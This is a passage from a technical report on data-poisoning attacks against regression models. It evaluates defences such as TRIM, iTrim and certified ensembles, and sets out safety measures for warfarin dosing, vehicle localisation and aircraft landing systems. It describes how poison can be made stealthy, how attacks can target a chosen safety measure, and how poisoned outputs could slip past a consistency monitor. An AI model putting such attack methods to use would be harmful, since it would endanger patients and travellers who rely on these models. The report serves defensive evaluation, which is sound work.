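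Several established defences performed poorly in tests that covered Huber regression; TRIM, which repeatedly discards the records that fit worst; and SEVER, which discards records with an unusual pull on the model. When the attack was designed mainly for stealth, most defences had a negative gain. Even when stealth was not a goal, some defences helped only at poisoning rates below roughly 15% and did harm at higher rates. Huber regression performed badly on three of the four datasets. Neural networks were generally harder to defend than linear models.

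The formula caps gains at 100% but puts no limit on losses. A defence that halves the error on one dataset and doubles it on another has gains of 50% and −100%, which average −25%, even though the error ratios (0.5 and 2) cancel when multiplied.

The gain also depends on how much damage there was to undo. The table partly illustrates this with the house-price results of Jagielski and colleagues for ridge regression, converted into gains. RANSAC fits models to random subsets of the data and rejects those with too many outliers, and RONI discards records that appear to worsen predictions.

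| Defence | MSE as a multiple of the clean model's | Defence gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 0 |
| Huber regression | 197.5 | −228% |
| RONI | 71.1 | −18% |
| RANSAC | 4.66 | 92% |
| TRIM | within about 1% of 1 | 98% |

Huber regression made the poisoned model 3.28 times worse. RANSAC left an error more than four times as large as TRIM's, although its gain looks close to TRIM's.

The warfarin experiment of Müller and colleagues shows the other side. Their defence, iTrim, brought the median MAE down from 11.07 to 8.51 mg a week, against 8.49 for the clean models. That is almost complete recovery, but the gain in MAE is only 23%, because 2% poison had raised the error by less than a third. No defence can gain more than 1 − clean error/poisoned error without beating the clean model. A second figure avoids this problem:

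share of damage undone = (undefended error − defended error)/(undefended error − clean error)

This measure is 99% for iTrim when calculated from the medians, and 94% for RANSAC on house prices. It becomes unstable when the attack does hardly any damage, so reports should always give the plain errors as well.

### Why the results disagree

One study found that TRIM almost eliminated the damage, another that iTrim returned warfarin errors to 1.00 times their clean value, and a third that TRIM often made things worse. They tested different attacks and gave the defences different information:

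| | Jagielski and colleagues | Müller and colleagues | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 4–20% | 2% for warfarin | Up to 45% |
| Poisoned records | Far from the correct line | Ordinary features, extreme answers | Close to the genuine data when stealthy |
| Records to discard | Exact number supplied | Estimated from training error | 40% at every rate |

How well Huber regression resists poisoning depends on the attack. In the warfarin data, the false answers were extreme, so they produced the large residuals that Huber regression is designed to discount, and its MAE hardly rose even before iTrim was applied. Jagielski and colleagues chose their poison to do as much damage as possible to a linear model. Huber regression failed against it, which they attribute to the poison's resemblance to genuine data. But TRIM removed the poison by its large residuals, so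 most of it can't have been close to the correct line. More likely, the poison pulled the fitted line so far that genuine records began to look like the outliers.

The power company's data show how this happens. When one of the four records is false, the residuals from the flat line are 4, 8 and 14 megawatts for the genuine days and 18 for the false one. TRIM, set to discard one record, discards the false one and recovers the clean line. The MSE on the genuine days falls from 92 to 2, a 98% reduction.

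Now suppose there are two copies of the false record among five. The fitted line rises with temperature, and the genuine record at 20 °C has the largest residual, 19.6 megawatts, while each false record has a residual of only 12.4. TRIM starts from this line and is again set to discard the correct number of records, which is now two. It first drops that genuine record and one false one. After refitting, it drops two genuine records and keeps both false ones, and further refitting does not change this selection. The MSE on the genuine days rises from 172 without a defence to 462 with TRIM, a gain of −168%.

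Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw the same reversal in a larger artificial example, where TRIM began to fail at a poisoning rate of about 24% even though it was given the exact number of poisoned records. Their stealthy attacks make the problem worse, because poison that lies near the genuine data produces no large residuals to detect.

Part of the disagreement also comes from whether the defender knows the poisoning rate. Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the exact rate, but Müller and colleagues object that a real owner could not do this. Their iTrim runs TRIM with several guesses, from zero to a chosen maximum. As the guess rises, training error falls steeply while TRIM is still removing poison, then levels off. iTrim uses the first guess at which the error has levelled off. Across the 26 datasets, this worked better than giving TRIM a fixed guess of 14%, especially when the true rate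 was much lower. iTrim relies on poison fitting much worse than genuine data, so under a stealthy attack the training error might not show a clear point where it levels off. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test iTrim.

They set the rejection rate at 40% of the records, for the defences that need one, to cope with the highest poisoning rates. At a poisoning rate of 7.5%, their loan data contained 252 poisoned records out of 3,361. Rejecting 40% means rejecting about 1,344, of which at least 1,092 must be genuine. Losing so many genuine records could explain some of the negative gains at low poisoning rates. But it explains the overall pattern poorly, because TRIM and SEVER usually did better at low rates, where 40% was furthest from the actual rate, than at high rates, where it was nearly right. It also can't explain Huber regression's failures, since that method discards no records.

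BayesClean, the defence introduced in the same study, needs no estimate of the poisoning rate. It rejects records that lie outside a band around the model's predictions, and the band widens as the predictions become less certain. It did better than most rival defences once poison exceeded 20–30% of the data. All three studies introduced a defence that did well against the attacks in the same paper, but none of these results shows how a defence would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

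### Four errors for every defence

A defence also acts on data that nobody has poisoned. Testing it properly takes four results: the error on clean and on poisoned training data, each with and without the defence. Here is an invented example for a strict filter, with MSE measured on one trusted test set:

| Training data | No defence | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 5 |
| Poisoned | 25 | 7 |

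Without a defence, the attack raises the MSE by 21. The filter lowers the poisoned model's MSE by 72%, which removes 18 of those 21 units. It also raises the clean model's MSE by 1, or 25% (top row), because it discards genuine records.

Leaving out a cell can make a bad defence look good. With the filter in place, poisoning raises the MSE by 2, from 5 to 7. A defence that ignored the training data and always predicted the same number would show no rise, even though its MSE might be 100 in both rows.

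Whether the filter is worth using depends on how likely poisoning is. It lowers the MSE by 18 if the data are poisoned and raises it by 1 if they are clean, so it reduces the expected MSE when the chance of poisoning is above 1 in 19, or about 5%. Suppose a milder filter has an MSE of 4.1 on clean data and 12 on poisoned data. At a 10% chance of poisoning, the expected MSE is 6.1 with no defence, 5.2 with the strict filter and 4.9 with the mild one. The strict filter becomes the better choice above about 15%. Where a poisoned model could injure someone, the bottom row may deserve more weight than it has in this calculation.

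The owner doesn't know which row applies, so the defence must have the same settings in both. Tests that give TRIM the exact number of poisoned records don't meet this requirement. On clean data that number is zero, so TRIM discards nothing and the test can't show any harm from using it. A fair test would give TRIM the same guess at the poisoned share, such as 10%, in both rows.

Müller and colleagues require that a defence should not spoil unpoisoned data, but their warfarin table has no result for iTrim on clean data. With iTrim applied to poisoned data, the MAE relative to the clean model was 2% lower for the neural network and 3% higher for support vector regression, which also lost 2.9% of its acceptable doses.

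Filling in the missing cell can also show where an improvement comes from. In one test by Jagielski and colleagues, a LASSO model of house prices defended by TRIM had an MSE 6.42% lower than the clean model's. Removing the poison alone should not push the error below the clean model's. TRIM may also have discarded some unusual but genuine houses. Running TRIM on the clean data, with the same number of points discarded, would show whether such discards lower the error.

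## Proving a limit on the damage

The damage measured in an experiment is only a lower bound on the worst possible damage, because a better attack might do more. On house price data, the best attack by Jagielski and colleagues gave a LASSO model almost seven times the MSE that the baseline attack they started from did, so an evaluator who had only the baseline would have badly understated the damage.

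A proven upper bound limits the damage that any attack within a stated budget can do, including attacks nobody has invented yet, provided the proof's assumptions hold. The bound can be much higher than the damage an attacker could actually achieve, so it is most informative when reported with the measured damage from a known attack. If the best known attack raises the MSE to 20 and the proven upper bound is 25, the worst case is between 20 and 25.

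Attacks and proofs swap roles when the question is how few changes to the training data would cause a stated harm. A successful attack with 35 changes shows that the answer is at most 35, and a proof that 20 changes cannot cause that harm shows that it is at least 21. Finding the exact number can be very hard. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete for linear classifiers, so no known method solves every case quickly. The paper computes lower and upper bounds instead.

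### TRIM's bound on average error

Jagielski and colleagues prove an upper bound for their defence TRIM, which keeps as many records as there are clean ones, n, and tries to choose those that a model fits best. With α for the ratio of poisoned to clean records, the theorem covers at least (1 − α)n of the clean training records:

MSE on those records ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) × training loss of the clean model

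This factor is 1.25 when α is 20%. The proof assumes that TRIM finds the set of n records with the lowest possible loss. The n clean records are one of the sets it could have chosen, so the total loss on the chosen set is no higher than the clean model's total loss. At most αn of the chosen records are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. The average loss on those clean records is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's average loss, and 1/(1 − α) equals 1 + α/(1 − α).

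The theorem holds for any distribution of clean data and any choice of poison, provided that clean records outnumber poisoned ones, the defender knows how many of each there are, and TRIM finds the best possible set of records. The actual algorithm improves its choice step by step and may stop at a worse set. For ridge regression and LASSO, the loss on the right-hand side also includes the penalty on large weights, which loosens the bound.

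The theorem's main weakness is that it leaves out up to αn clean records, and the errors on those can be any size. In the power company's data, with three genuine records and two copies of the false one, α is 2/3 and the factor is 3. The clean MSE is 2, so the theorem guarantees an MSE of at most 6 on at least one genuine day. TRIM ends with a line that passes exactly through the genuine record at 0 °C and both false ones. Its training loss is zero, so no other set can have a lower loss and the theorem holds. The forecasts for the other two genuine days are wrong by 19 and 32 megawatts.

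The same gap exists at lower ratios. Suppose the cases in the hundred-case example were the clean training records and the attacker added four false ones. The theorem would then guarantee an MSE of at most 4.17 on at least 96 of the clean records. That rules out attack A, which damages every case, but allows attacks B and C, which leave 96 cases untouched.

Jagielski and colleagues argue that the MSE on the covered records must be close to the MSE on all the clean data when α is small. That would be reasonable if the covered records were selected at random, but they are the clean records that the poisoned model fits well.

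Even a bound on the MSE across all of a clinic's patients would do little to limit the error for any one patient. If the MSE across 1,000 patients cannot exceed 5, their squared errors can add up to 5,000, so a single patient's error could still be about 70 units (70² is 4,900).

### The worst MSE for a database index

A much tighter bound exists for one narrow kind of regression. A database can store its keys, such as customer numbers, in sorted order and use a straight line to predict each key's position. The line approximates the keys' cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of keys at or below any value. The database searches around the predicted position, so larger errors slow the search. An attacker who adds a key moves every later key down one place.

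*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) proves that if adding one key can raise the MSE, the most damaging choice is always next to an existing key. An earlier attack used this rule without proof and added several keys by repeating the best single step. Sato and colleagues show that this step-by-step attack is not always the most damaging. With the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, it adds 12 and then 10, which raises the MSE from 0.13 to 0.56. Adding 37 and 38 instead raises it to 0.60.

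Researchers have also derived an upper bound on the MSE that any attack with a given number of keys can cause. In 3,000 test cases for which they had computed the most damaging attack exactly, the bound was never more than 1.092 times that attack's MSE. In another comparison, the bound was on average 1.03 times the MSE caused by the step-by-step attack, and at most 1.25 times. The damage measured from an attack on these indexes is therefore usually close to the worst possible.

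This conclusion does not carry over to drug doses or house prices. In the proof, a key's value determines its position, so the attacker cannot choose the position the model is meant to predict, and the added keys must lie between the smallest and largest genuine ones. The MSE in the proof measures how badly a line fits the poisoned list, including the attacker's keys, whereas a trusted test set would contain only the keys that genuine users look up.

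### Guaranteeing a single prediction

Some proofs cover individual predictions. Certified robustness is the number of training-set changes proven unable to push a given prediction outside stated bounds. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) object that bounds on mean error, like TRIM's, don't show how far each prediction can move. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, they build models whose individual predictions can be certified.

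Their simplest method for general models divides the training records into separate blocks and trains one submodel on each. A fixed rule assigns each record to a block using only the record itself, so adding or deleting a record affects only one block. Each submodel predicts a number as its vote, and the median vote is the final prediction. A mean would not work because its breakdown point is 0.

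The guarantee comes from counting. Assume the worst, that one changed record lets the attacker set its submodel's vote to any value. For an odd number T of submodels, the median stays within an upper limit as long as at least (T + 1)/2 votes do. Hence

safe replacements = votes within the limit − (T + 1)/2

In Hammoudeh and Lowd's example, the votes are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the prediction must not exceed 5.4. Four votes are within the limit and three must remain there, so one replacement is safe.

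The count is different for a model that predicts the median answer of all training records within a fixed distance of the new case. The votes are then the answers themselves, and an attacker adds or removes votes instead of replacing them. The number of safe insertions or deletions is

2 × votes within the limit − T − 1

which is 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 in the example. The table checks both results, with ∞ for a vote that the attacker has made enormous:

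| Attacker's changes | Votes | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| One replacement | 3, 4, 5, 6, ∞ | 5 |
| Two replacements | 4, 5, 6, ∞, ∞ | 6 |
| Two insertions | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, ∞, ∞ | 5 |
| Three insertions | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, ∞, ∞, ∞ | 5.5 |
| Two deletions | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| Three deletions | 5, 6 | 5.5 |

If there is also a lower limit, the guarantee is the smaller of the counts for the two limits. For example, if predictions below 3.5 were also unacceptable, only three of the five votes would be above that limit, so the guarantee would not cover even one replacement.

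The blocks must be kept completely separate. If the owner scaled every feature by its average over the whole training set, one false record would affect all the submodels, so Hammoudeh and Lowd do not standardise the data for their ensembles. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the old and new versions may belong to different blocks.

### Certified accuracy

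Hammoudeh and Lowd turn these guarantees into a measure for a whole test set by placing the limits the same distance above and below each correct answer. Certified accuracy at a budget of r changes is the share of test cases whose predictions provably stay within the limits after any r changes. With no changes, it is 1 minus the exceedance rate. At a larger budget, no attack of that size can raise the exceedance rate above 1 minus the certified accuracy. The true worst case may be milder, because the calculation allows different poison for each test case, while a real attacker must use the same poison for all of them.

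The paper's headline results are guarantees for up to 50% of predictions when an attacker changes 1% of the training set, and up to 30% at 4%. Both are best cases. The table gives the certified accuracy on all five regression datasets at the tested budget closest to 1%, using the ensembles with the smallest blocks:

| Dataset | Training records | Error limit | Changes | Ensemble, insertions and deletions | Ensemble, deletions only | Nearest neighbours |
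|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames house prices | 2,600 | 15% of price | 20 (0.8%) | 56.4% | 57.9% | 51.2% |
| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 3 years | 30 (1.2%) | 49.0% | 52.9% | 28.5% |
| Austin house prices | 12,000 | 15% of price | 120 (1.0%) | 14.6% | 18.9% | 31.6% |
| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 15% of price | 450 (0.9%) | 0 | 17.9% | 10.7% |
| Ground temperature | 308,000 | 3 °C | 2,400 (0.8%) | 0 | 9.9% | 20.5% |

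The ensembles in the table are a refinement in which several submodels share each block. The nearest-neighbour model takes the half of the training records most similar to the new case and predicts their median answer. Its guarantee covers insertions as well as deletions. This model produced the 30% result at 4% corruption on the Ames data.

The 50% result came from the deletions-only ensembles on the Ames and life-expectancy data. Hammoudeh and Lowd improved the count for these ensembles by checking whether a submodel's vote stays within the limit after losing any single record. If it does, an attacker needs at least two deletions to corrupt that vote. They had no efficient way to run this check for insertions, which most of the attacks in this report use. The guarantee still helps an owner whose data may already contain inserted poison, for the same reason that the removal test of Broderick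 and colleagues does.

The zeros in the table occur because an ensemble of T separate submodels can never guarantee a prediction against more than (T − 1)/2 changes. Corrupting one more vote gives the attacker a majority. For the temperature data, the limit with 3,001 submodels is 1,500 changes, about 0.5% of the records. At 600 changes, or 0.2%, the ensemble with shared blocks still had a certified accuracy of 66.9%.

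The error limit also strongly affects the results. As Hammoudeh and Lowd widened the limit, certified accuracy generally rose in a roughly straight line and then levelled off. A certified accuracy figure therefore means little unless the budget and the limit are both given.

### The price in clean accuracy

More submodels allow a larger budget, but each one learns from fewer records. On the Ames data, with a separate block for each submodel, the results were as follows:

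| Model | Houses per submodel | Within 15% of price, no poison | Guaranteed at 20 changes | Guaranteed at 40 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2,600 | 90.4% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 25 submodels | about 104 | 83.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 125 submodels | about 21 | 71.2% | 44.9% | 2.5% |
| 251 submodels | about 10 | 63.4% | 51.8% | 37.1% |

With 251 submodels, the exceedance rate on unpoisoned data is 36.6%, compared with 9.6% for one ordinary model. Buyers and sellers would face that extra error every day, even without an attack. For a hospital, the extra error could easily outweigh the protection.

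Using many submodels reduces accuracy much less when data are plentiful and a simple model is enough. On diamond prices, 1,001 submodels with about 48 records each were within the limit 75.2% of the time, slightly more often than a single model (73.6%). On the temperature data, 3,001 submodels were within the limit 86.7% of the time, compared with 85.9% for a single model.

Hammoudeh and Lowd divided their records at random. Dividing by contributor might suit the warfarin data better, since those records came from 59 contributors. If each submodel were trained on one contributor's records, a dishonest contributor could corrupt only one vote, however many false records it sent, unless it also submitted records under another name. This would need testing, because submodels trained on only a few records would probably predict poorly.

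### What an uncertified prediction means

A prediction may lack a guarantee even if an attacker cannot change it. With 251 submodels and a budget of 20 changes, about 48% of the Ames predictions had no guarantee. About 37% of all predictions were outside the limit before any attack, so there was no accuracy to guarantee. The remaining 12% or so were accurate on clean data, but the proof could not show that they would stay accurate.

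An attack with 20 changes may exist for some of these. For others, the proof is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that one changed record can move a submodel's vote to any value. The diamond results suggest how much this assumption can weaken the guarantee. When the attacker could only delete records, the better count raised certified accuracy at 450 changes from 0 to 17.9%, with no change to the model's predictions. An evaluator can narrow the uncertainty by running a real attack on the uncertified cases and reporting the shares that are guaranteed, successfully attacked and unresolved.

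Certified accuracy also requires correct answers, which a hospital does not have for a new patient. The hospital could instead set limits around the predicted dose. The guarantee would then show that a few false records could not have moved the dose far, but not that the dose was accurate.

### Newer work

Little research on certified regression has appeared since then, but one direct successor came out this month. In *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression*, Blum and Nguyen (2026) calculate every value that a prediction could take if at most b training records are false. They assume that the correct answer changes by no more than a known amount, L, per unit of distance between two cases.

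Suppose the power company knows that demand never changes by more than 1.5 megawatts per degree. Its record of 40 megawatts at 10 °C then limits demand at 15 °C to between 32.5 and 47.5 megawatts. The record of 34 at 20 °C gives a range of 26.5 to 41.5, and the record of 52 at 0 °C gives 29.5 to 74.5. If all three records are genuine, demand must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 32.5 and 41.5. If one of them might be false, the method ignores the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, and the range widens to 29.5 to 47.5.

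The attacker then adds a record of 66 megawatts at 20 °C. This record contradicts the genuine records at 10 °C and 20 °C, and removing any other single record would still leave a contradiction. If at most one record is false, it must be the attacker's, and the range returns to 32.5 to 41.5. Actual demand on the 15 °C test day was 38 megawatts, while the poisoned least squares line predicted 48.

The possible values can also form separate ranges. In Blum and Nguyen's example, two nearby records have answers of 10 and −10, and at most one record is false. The prediction must then be between 9 and 10 or between −10 and −9. A single interval from −10 to 10 would consist mostly of impossible values.

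The method needs no special ensemble, but it makes strong assumptions. The correct function must fit every clean record exactly, so two genuine 20 °C days with demands of 34 and 35 megawatts would count as a contradiction. The user must also know L, because the guarantee fails if the chosen value is too small, and the range becomes too wide to be useful if it is too large. The main paper contains proofs and no experiments. Blum and Nguyen describe the more realistic case, where the function fits the clean data only approximately, as an open problem that is especially important for linear regression.

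Other recent work tries to certify ordinary training methods. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general framework that is both sound and complete for unmodified training. A sound method never certifies a vulnerable prediction, and a complete one certifies every safe prediction, so any prediction left uncertified would be vulnerable. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) derives worst-case guarantees against an attacker who knows the model, its starting values, the data and the settings. The paper describes its approach as complementary to methods that combine many submodels. If the approach could prove that a regression submodel withstands several insertions, ensembles like Hammoudeh and Lowd's could guarantee predictions against larger attack budgets without dividing the data into smaller blocks.

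## Choosing and reporting measures for a safety-critical task

A hospital or carmaker has to use measurements and proofs to decide whether a model is safe to use. Poisoning research seldom addresses that decision, because most of its experiments compare attacks or defences with one another. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) describes the same pattern across machine learning, where evaluations mostly compare models, although a high-risk use needs evidence about the specific application. Its example is a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

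### From the injury to the measure

This procedure starts from the harm and doesn't reach a formula until the fourth step.

1. Name the injury or failure in ordinary words, such as a major bleed in the first weeks of treatment or a car leaving its lane.
2. Find which prediction errors cause it. Follow the prediction through the system that uses it, and ask how large the error must be, in which direction, for which cases and for how long.
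3. Fix the limits before running any attack, and write down the reasons for them.
4. Pick one primary measure and the worst value of it that would still allow the model into use.
5. Add companion measures for the harm that the primary measure misses, each with a limit of its own.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that selecting measures, balancing them, choosing the test data and setting the acceptance level all involve judging which errors are tolerable. That is a good reason for clinicians or safety engineers to make these choices, rather than whoever trained the model.

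Having a single primary measure keeps an evaluator from searching for a convenient result. If an evaluator checks ten independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. An evaluator who can choose among the ten after seeing the results can just as easily find a measure that makes the damage look small.

| Shape of the harm | Primary measure | Blind spot | Companion |
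|---|---|---|---|
| Any error past a limit | Exceedance rate at that limit | How far past the limit the errors go | Tail mean |
| Harm growing with size | Mean cost, from a curve that gives the cost of each error | A few disasters among many cheap errors | Exceedance rate at the largest tolerable error |
| Harm in one direction | One-sided exceedance rate | Errors in the other direction | Exceedance rate in the other direction, and mean signed error |
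| Harm to a few chosen cases | Exceedance rate on the targeted inputs | Other inputs, and targets that nobody tested | Overall exceedance rate, and the largest rise in any group's error |

When a task fits more than one row, as many do, the primary measure should come from the row with the worst injury, and the other rows can supply measures to report alongside it.

### A dose-prediction example

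A wrong starting dose of warfarin is most dangerous before anyone checks its effect, so the acceptable error in the dose depends on how soon the hospital tests the patient's blood. A hospital that tests after three days can tolerate a larger error than one that tests after two weeks. The 20% limit in Müller and colleagues' warfarin experiment does not depend on when the blood is tested, so the limits and results that follow are invented.

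Suppose that a hospital's clinicians consider a starting dose unsafe if it is more than 50% above or 40% below what the patient needs. The primary measure is the share of patients outside that range. The hospital will accept at most 18%, because its doctors' own starting doses put 18% of patients outside the range, and a poisoned model should be no worse than having no model. It tests an attack at a poisoning rate of 2% on 3,000 patients:

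| Patients with an unsafe dose | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 450 (15%) | 600 (20%) |
| Dose too high | 270 | 470 |
| Dose too low | 180 | 130 |
| Among the 300 who need low doses | 105 (35%) | 195 (65%) |

The poisoned model fails. Overdoses rose by 200, but total dosing errors rose by only 150 because the poison pushed doses up and so corrected some that had been too low. Low-dose patients make up a tenth of the test set but account for 90 of the 150 additional errors.

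The hospital should test the model together with its safeguards. If the pharmacy's software rejects any weekly dose above 70 mg, no attack can double the dose of a patient who needs 50 mg, but a patient who needs 15 mg could still receive more than four times that dose.

### Position limits for road vehicles

A self-driving car has to know its own position well enough to stay in its lane. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, all of them at Ford, calculated the largest tolerable errors from US lane widths, road curvature and vehicle sizes. Engineers call these alert limits. The paper also gives a tighter accuracy requirement that 95% of errors should meet. For passenger vehicles the figures are:

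| Error | Freeway: alert limit | Freeway: 95% of errors within | Local street: alert limit | Local street: 95% of errors within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.57 m | 0.20 m | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
| Forwards or backwards | 1.40 m | 0.48 m | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
| Orientation | 1.50° | 0.51° | 0.50° | 0.17° |

These limits have a firmer basis than the usual 20% for doses, because they follow from the geometry of the road. They also rule out a single average of position error. On a freeway, an error of 0.8 m is tolerable along the lane but not across it, yet both add the same amount to the MSE. An evaluator can combine the three errors by dividing each one by its alert limit and keeping the largest result:

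scaled error = largest of |error| / alert limit

A position estimate with a scaled error above 1 is unsafe in at least one respect. The exceedance rate is the share of such estimates, and the tail mean of the scaled errors is a suitable measure to report with it. Each type of road needs its own rate. A poisoned model that is always 0.4 m off to the side always exceeds the local-street limit but never the freeway limit, so its overall rate would be 10% on a test set with 90% freeway and 10% local-street driving.

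The 95% figure is no substitute for the alert limit. If sideways errors on a freeway follow a normal distribution around zero and 95% of them are within 0.20 m, only about two in 100 million exceed the alert limit of 0.57 m. But poisoning can change the distribution of errors. A model with 96% of its errors within 0.20 m and the other 4% at one metre meets the accuracy requirement but exceeds the alert limit on one estimate in 25.

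To decide how often a car may exceed the limit, Reid and colleagues aim for the safety of commercial aviation, which they put at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. They assume one fatal crash for every 100 failures and split the permitted failures equally between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. The driving system, of which position estimation is only one part, may therefore fail once in 100 million miles.

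### Aircraft and monitored predictions

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) studies an aircraft that works out its position from images of the runway. A neural network predicts where known points, such as the runway's four corners, appear in the image, and gives an uncertainty for each. A geometric calculation converts these points into the aircraft's position and orientation. An earlier paper, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), added a monitor that detects and rejects faulty outputs by checking whether the points are consistent with one another.

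The 2026 paper adds a protection level, which is an upper bound on the error that holds with a stated probability even if the monitor has missed a fault. The aircraft uses the estimate only while the protection level is below the alert limit, and otherwise relies on other instruments.

With a monitor in place, the most dangerous result is an error beyond the alert limit in an estimate that the system has accepted. Aviation engineers call this hazardous misleading information:

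hazardous rate = (number of cases with |error| > alert limit and the estimate accepted) / n

Invented results for 10,000 approaches show how this rate can differ from the ordinary exceedance rate:

| | Clean model | Attack F | Attack G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors beyond the alert limit | 40 | 400 | 60 |
| Of these, accepted | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Safe estimates rejected | 100 | 900 | 100 |

Attack F has almost seven times the exceedance rate of attack G, but the system catches all but one of the large errors it causes. Attack G leaves 25 aircraft relying on a wrong position. Attack F still does damage because it makes the camera system unavailable on 1,299 approaches instead of 139. The share of rejected estimates therefore needs to be reported alongside the hazardous rate.

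Poisoning may be especially hard for this kind of monitor to detect. If all the predicted points shift together in a way that matches some other aircraft position, they still agree with one another, so the monitor can't detect the error. Bruvik and colleagues note that the protection level would be infinite without assumptions about which faults can occur, so the method works from a fixed list of possible faults. Poisoning might cause faults outside that list, because the same corrupted training affects every point the network predicts. The evaluator should also measure how often the true error exceeds the protection level and compare that rate with the stated probability.

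### Attacks aimed at the chosen measure

Most published attacks on regression maximise MSE, so counting unsafe predictions after one of them may understate how many a different attack could cause with the same amount of poison.

The hundred-case example gives a rough idea of the possible difference. Attack B put four cases past the safe limit of 10 units, with an MSE of 25. An attacker with a different aim could distribute about the same total squared error in other ways:

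| What the attacker maximises | Errors | MSE | Past the limit | Mean of worst 5% | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance rate | 21 of 10.1, 79 of 2 | 24.6 | 21% | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Tail mean | Five of 20.6, 95 of 2 | 25 | 5% | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Largest error | One of 45.9, 99 of 2 | 25 | 1% | 10.8 | 45.9 |

These figures come from arithmetic, not an experiment. A real attacker is limited by the amount of poison rather than by a fixed total of squared error, and can't place the errors so freely. But the MSE is about 25 in every row while the number of unsafe predictions ranges from 1 to 21, so the highest MSE an attack can reach is a poor guide to the highest exceedance rate.

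The test should therefore include at least one attack that maximises the primary measure. An exceedance rate changes in jumps, which makes it hard to maximise in small steps, so the attack may have to maximise a smooth approximation instead. If the limits differ by direction, each direction needs its own attack. If a monitor checks the predictions, the attack's objective should count only errors in predictions that the monitor accepts. Otherwise the search may produce something like attack F.

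The evaluator should still run the established MSE attacks and score them on the primary measure, because a well-developed attack designed to increase MSE may do more harm on that measure than a crude attack designed for it. Choosing the most harmful attack on validation data and then measuring its harm on the trusted test set keeps chance in the selection from inflating the reported result.

### How many test cases are enough

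Suppose that an attack produces no unsafe predictions in n test cases. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the true rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 100 cases and no failures, the true rate could still be about 3%. A claim that it is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, and more if any failures occur:

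| Unsafe predictions found | Cases needed to claim under 1% | Cases needed to claim under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 4 | about 910 | about 9,200 |

The evaluator has to fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases after a failure and stopping once the figures look better makes the true confidence lower than 95%.

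A model that meets the limit can still fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the claimed maximum, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 cases is only 22%. An evaluator who expects a rate close to the limit therefore needs far more than the minimum number of cases.

When failures occur, the uncertainty is wide. Four unsafe predictions in 100, as in attacks B and C, are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. In the invented hospital's test, 600 unsafe doses among 3,000 patients give a 95% interval of 18.6% to 21.5%, so the rate probably did not exceed the 18% limit by chance.

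Comparing the two models patient by patient makes the estimate of the damage more precise. Suppose that 210 of the hospital's patients moved from a safe dose to an unsafe one after poisoning and 60 moved the other way. The rise is (210 − 60)/3,000, or 5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(210 + 60 − 150²/3,000) / 3,000 = 0.54 percentage points

The 95% interval for the rise is 3.9 to 6.1 points. Treating the two results as if they came from different patients would widen it to between 3.1 and 6.9.

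All these calculations assume independent cases. A camera that takes ten images a second records 3,000 images in five minutes, which might cover a single landing, and an error in one image probably recurs in the next. The evaluator should therefore count landings rather than images. The 3/n rule also applies separately to each group. If a tenth of 3,000 patients need low doses, observing no failures among those 300 supports only the claim that their failure rate is under 1%.

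Safety estimates also depend on how many training runs are sampled. Testing one poisoned model on 3,000 patients measures that model precisely, but another run with different random splits could produce a worse one. Jagielski and colleagues used five runs. Even if none of the five models were dangerous, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of dangerous models would be 45%. With the ten runs Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used, it would be 26%. Getting it below 10% would take at least 29 runs, with no dangerous models among them.

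Some targets are too strict for this kind of test to verify. Showing by driving alone that a system fails less than once in 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a failure, and the evaluator would have to repeat those miles for every attack. Such claims must rest partly on the monitor, independent sensors and an analysis of how these fail.

These sample sizes apply only to attacks that the evaluator tried. The statistics work because the test patients are a random sample of the patients the model will serve, but the tested attacks are not a random sample, since a real attacker will look for the one that does the most harm. A test with three million cases would measure the effect of the tested attack extremely precisely, but it wouldn't measure how much harm a better attack could do. Only a proof, such as certified accuracy, covers untested attacks, and only those within its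 stated budget.

### What official texts require

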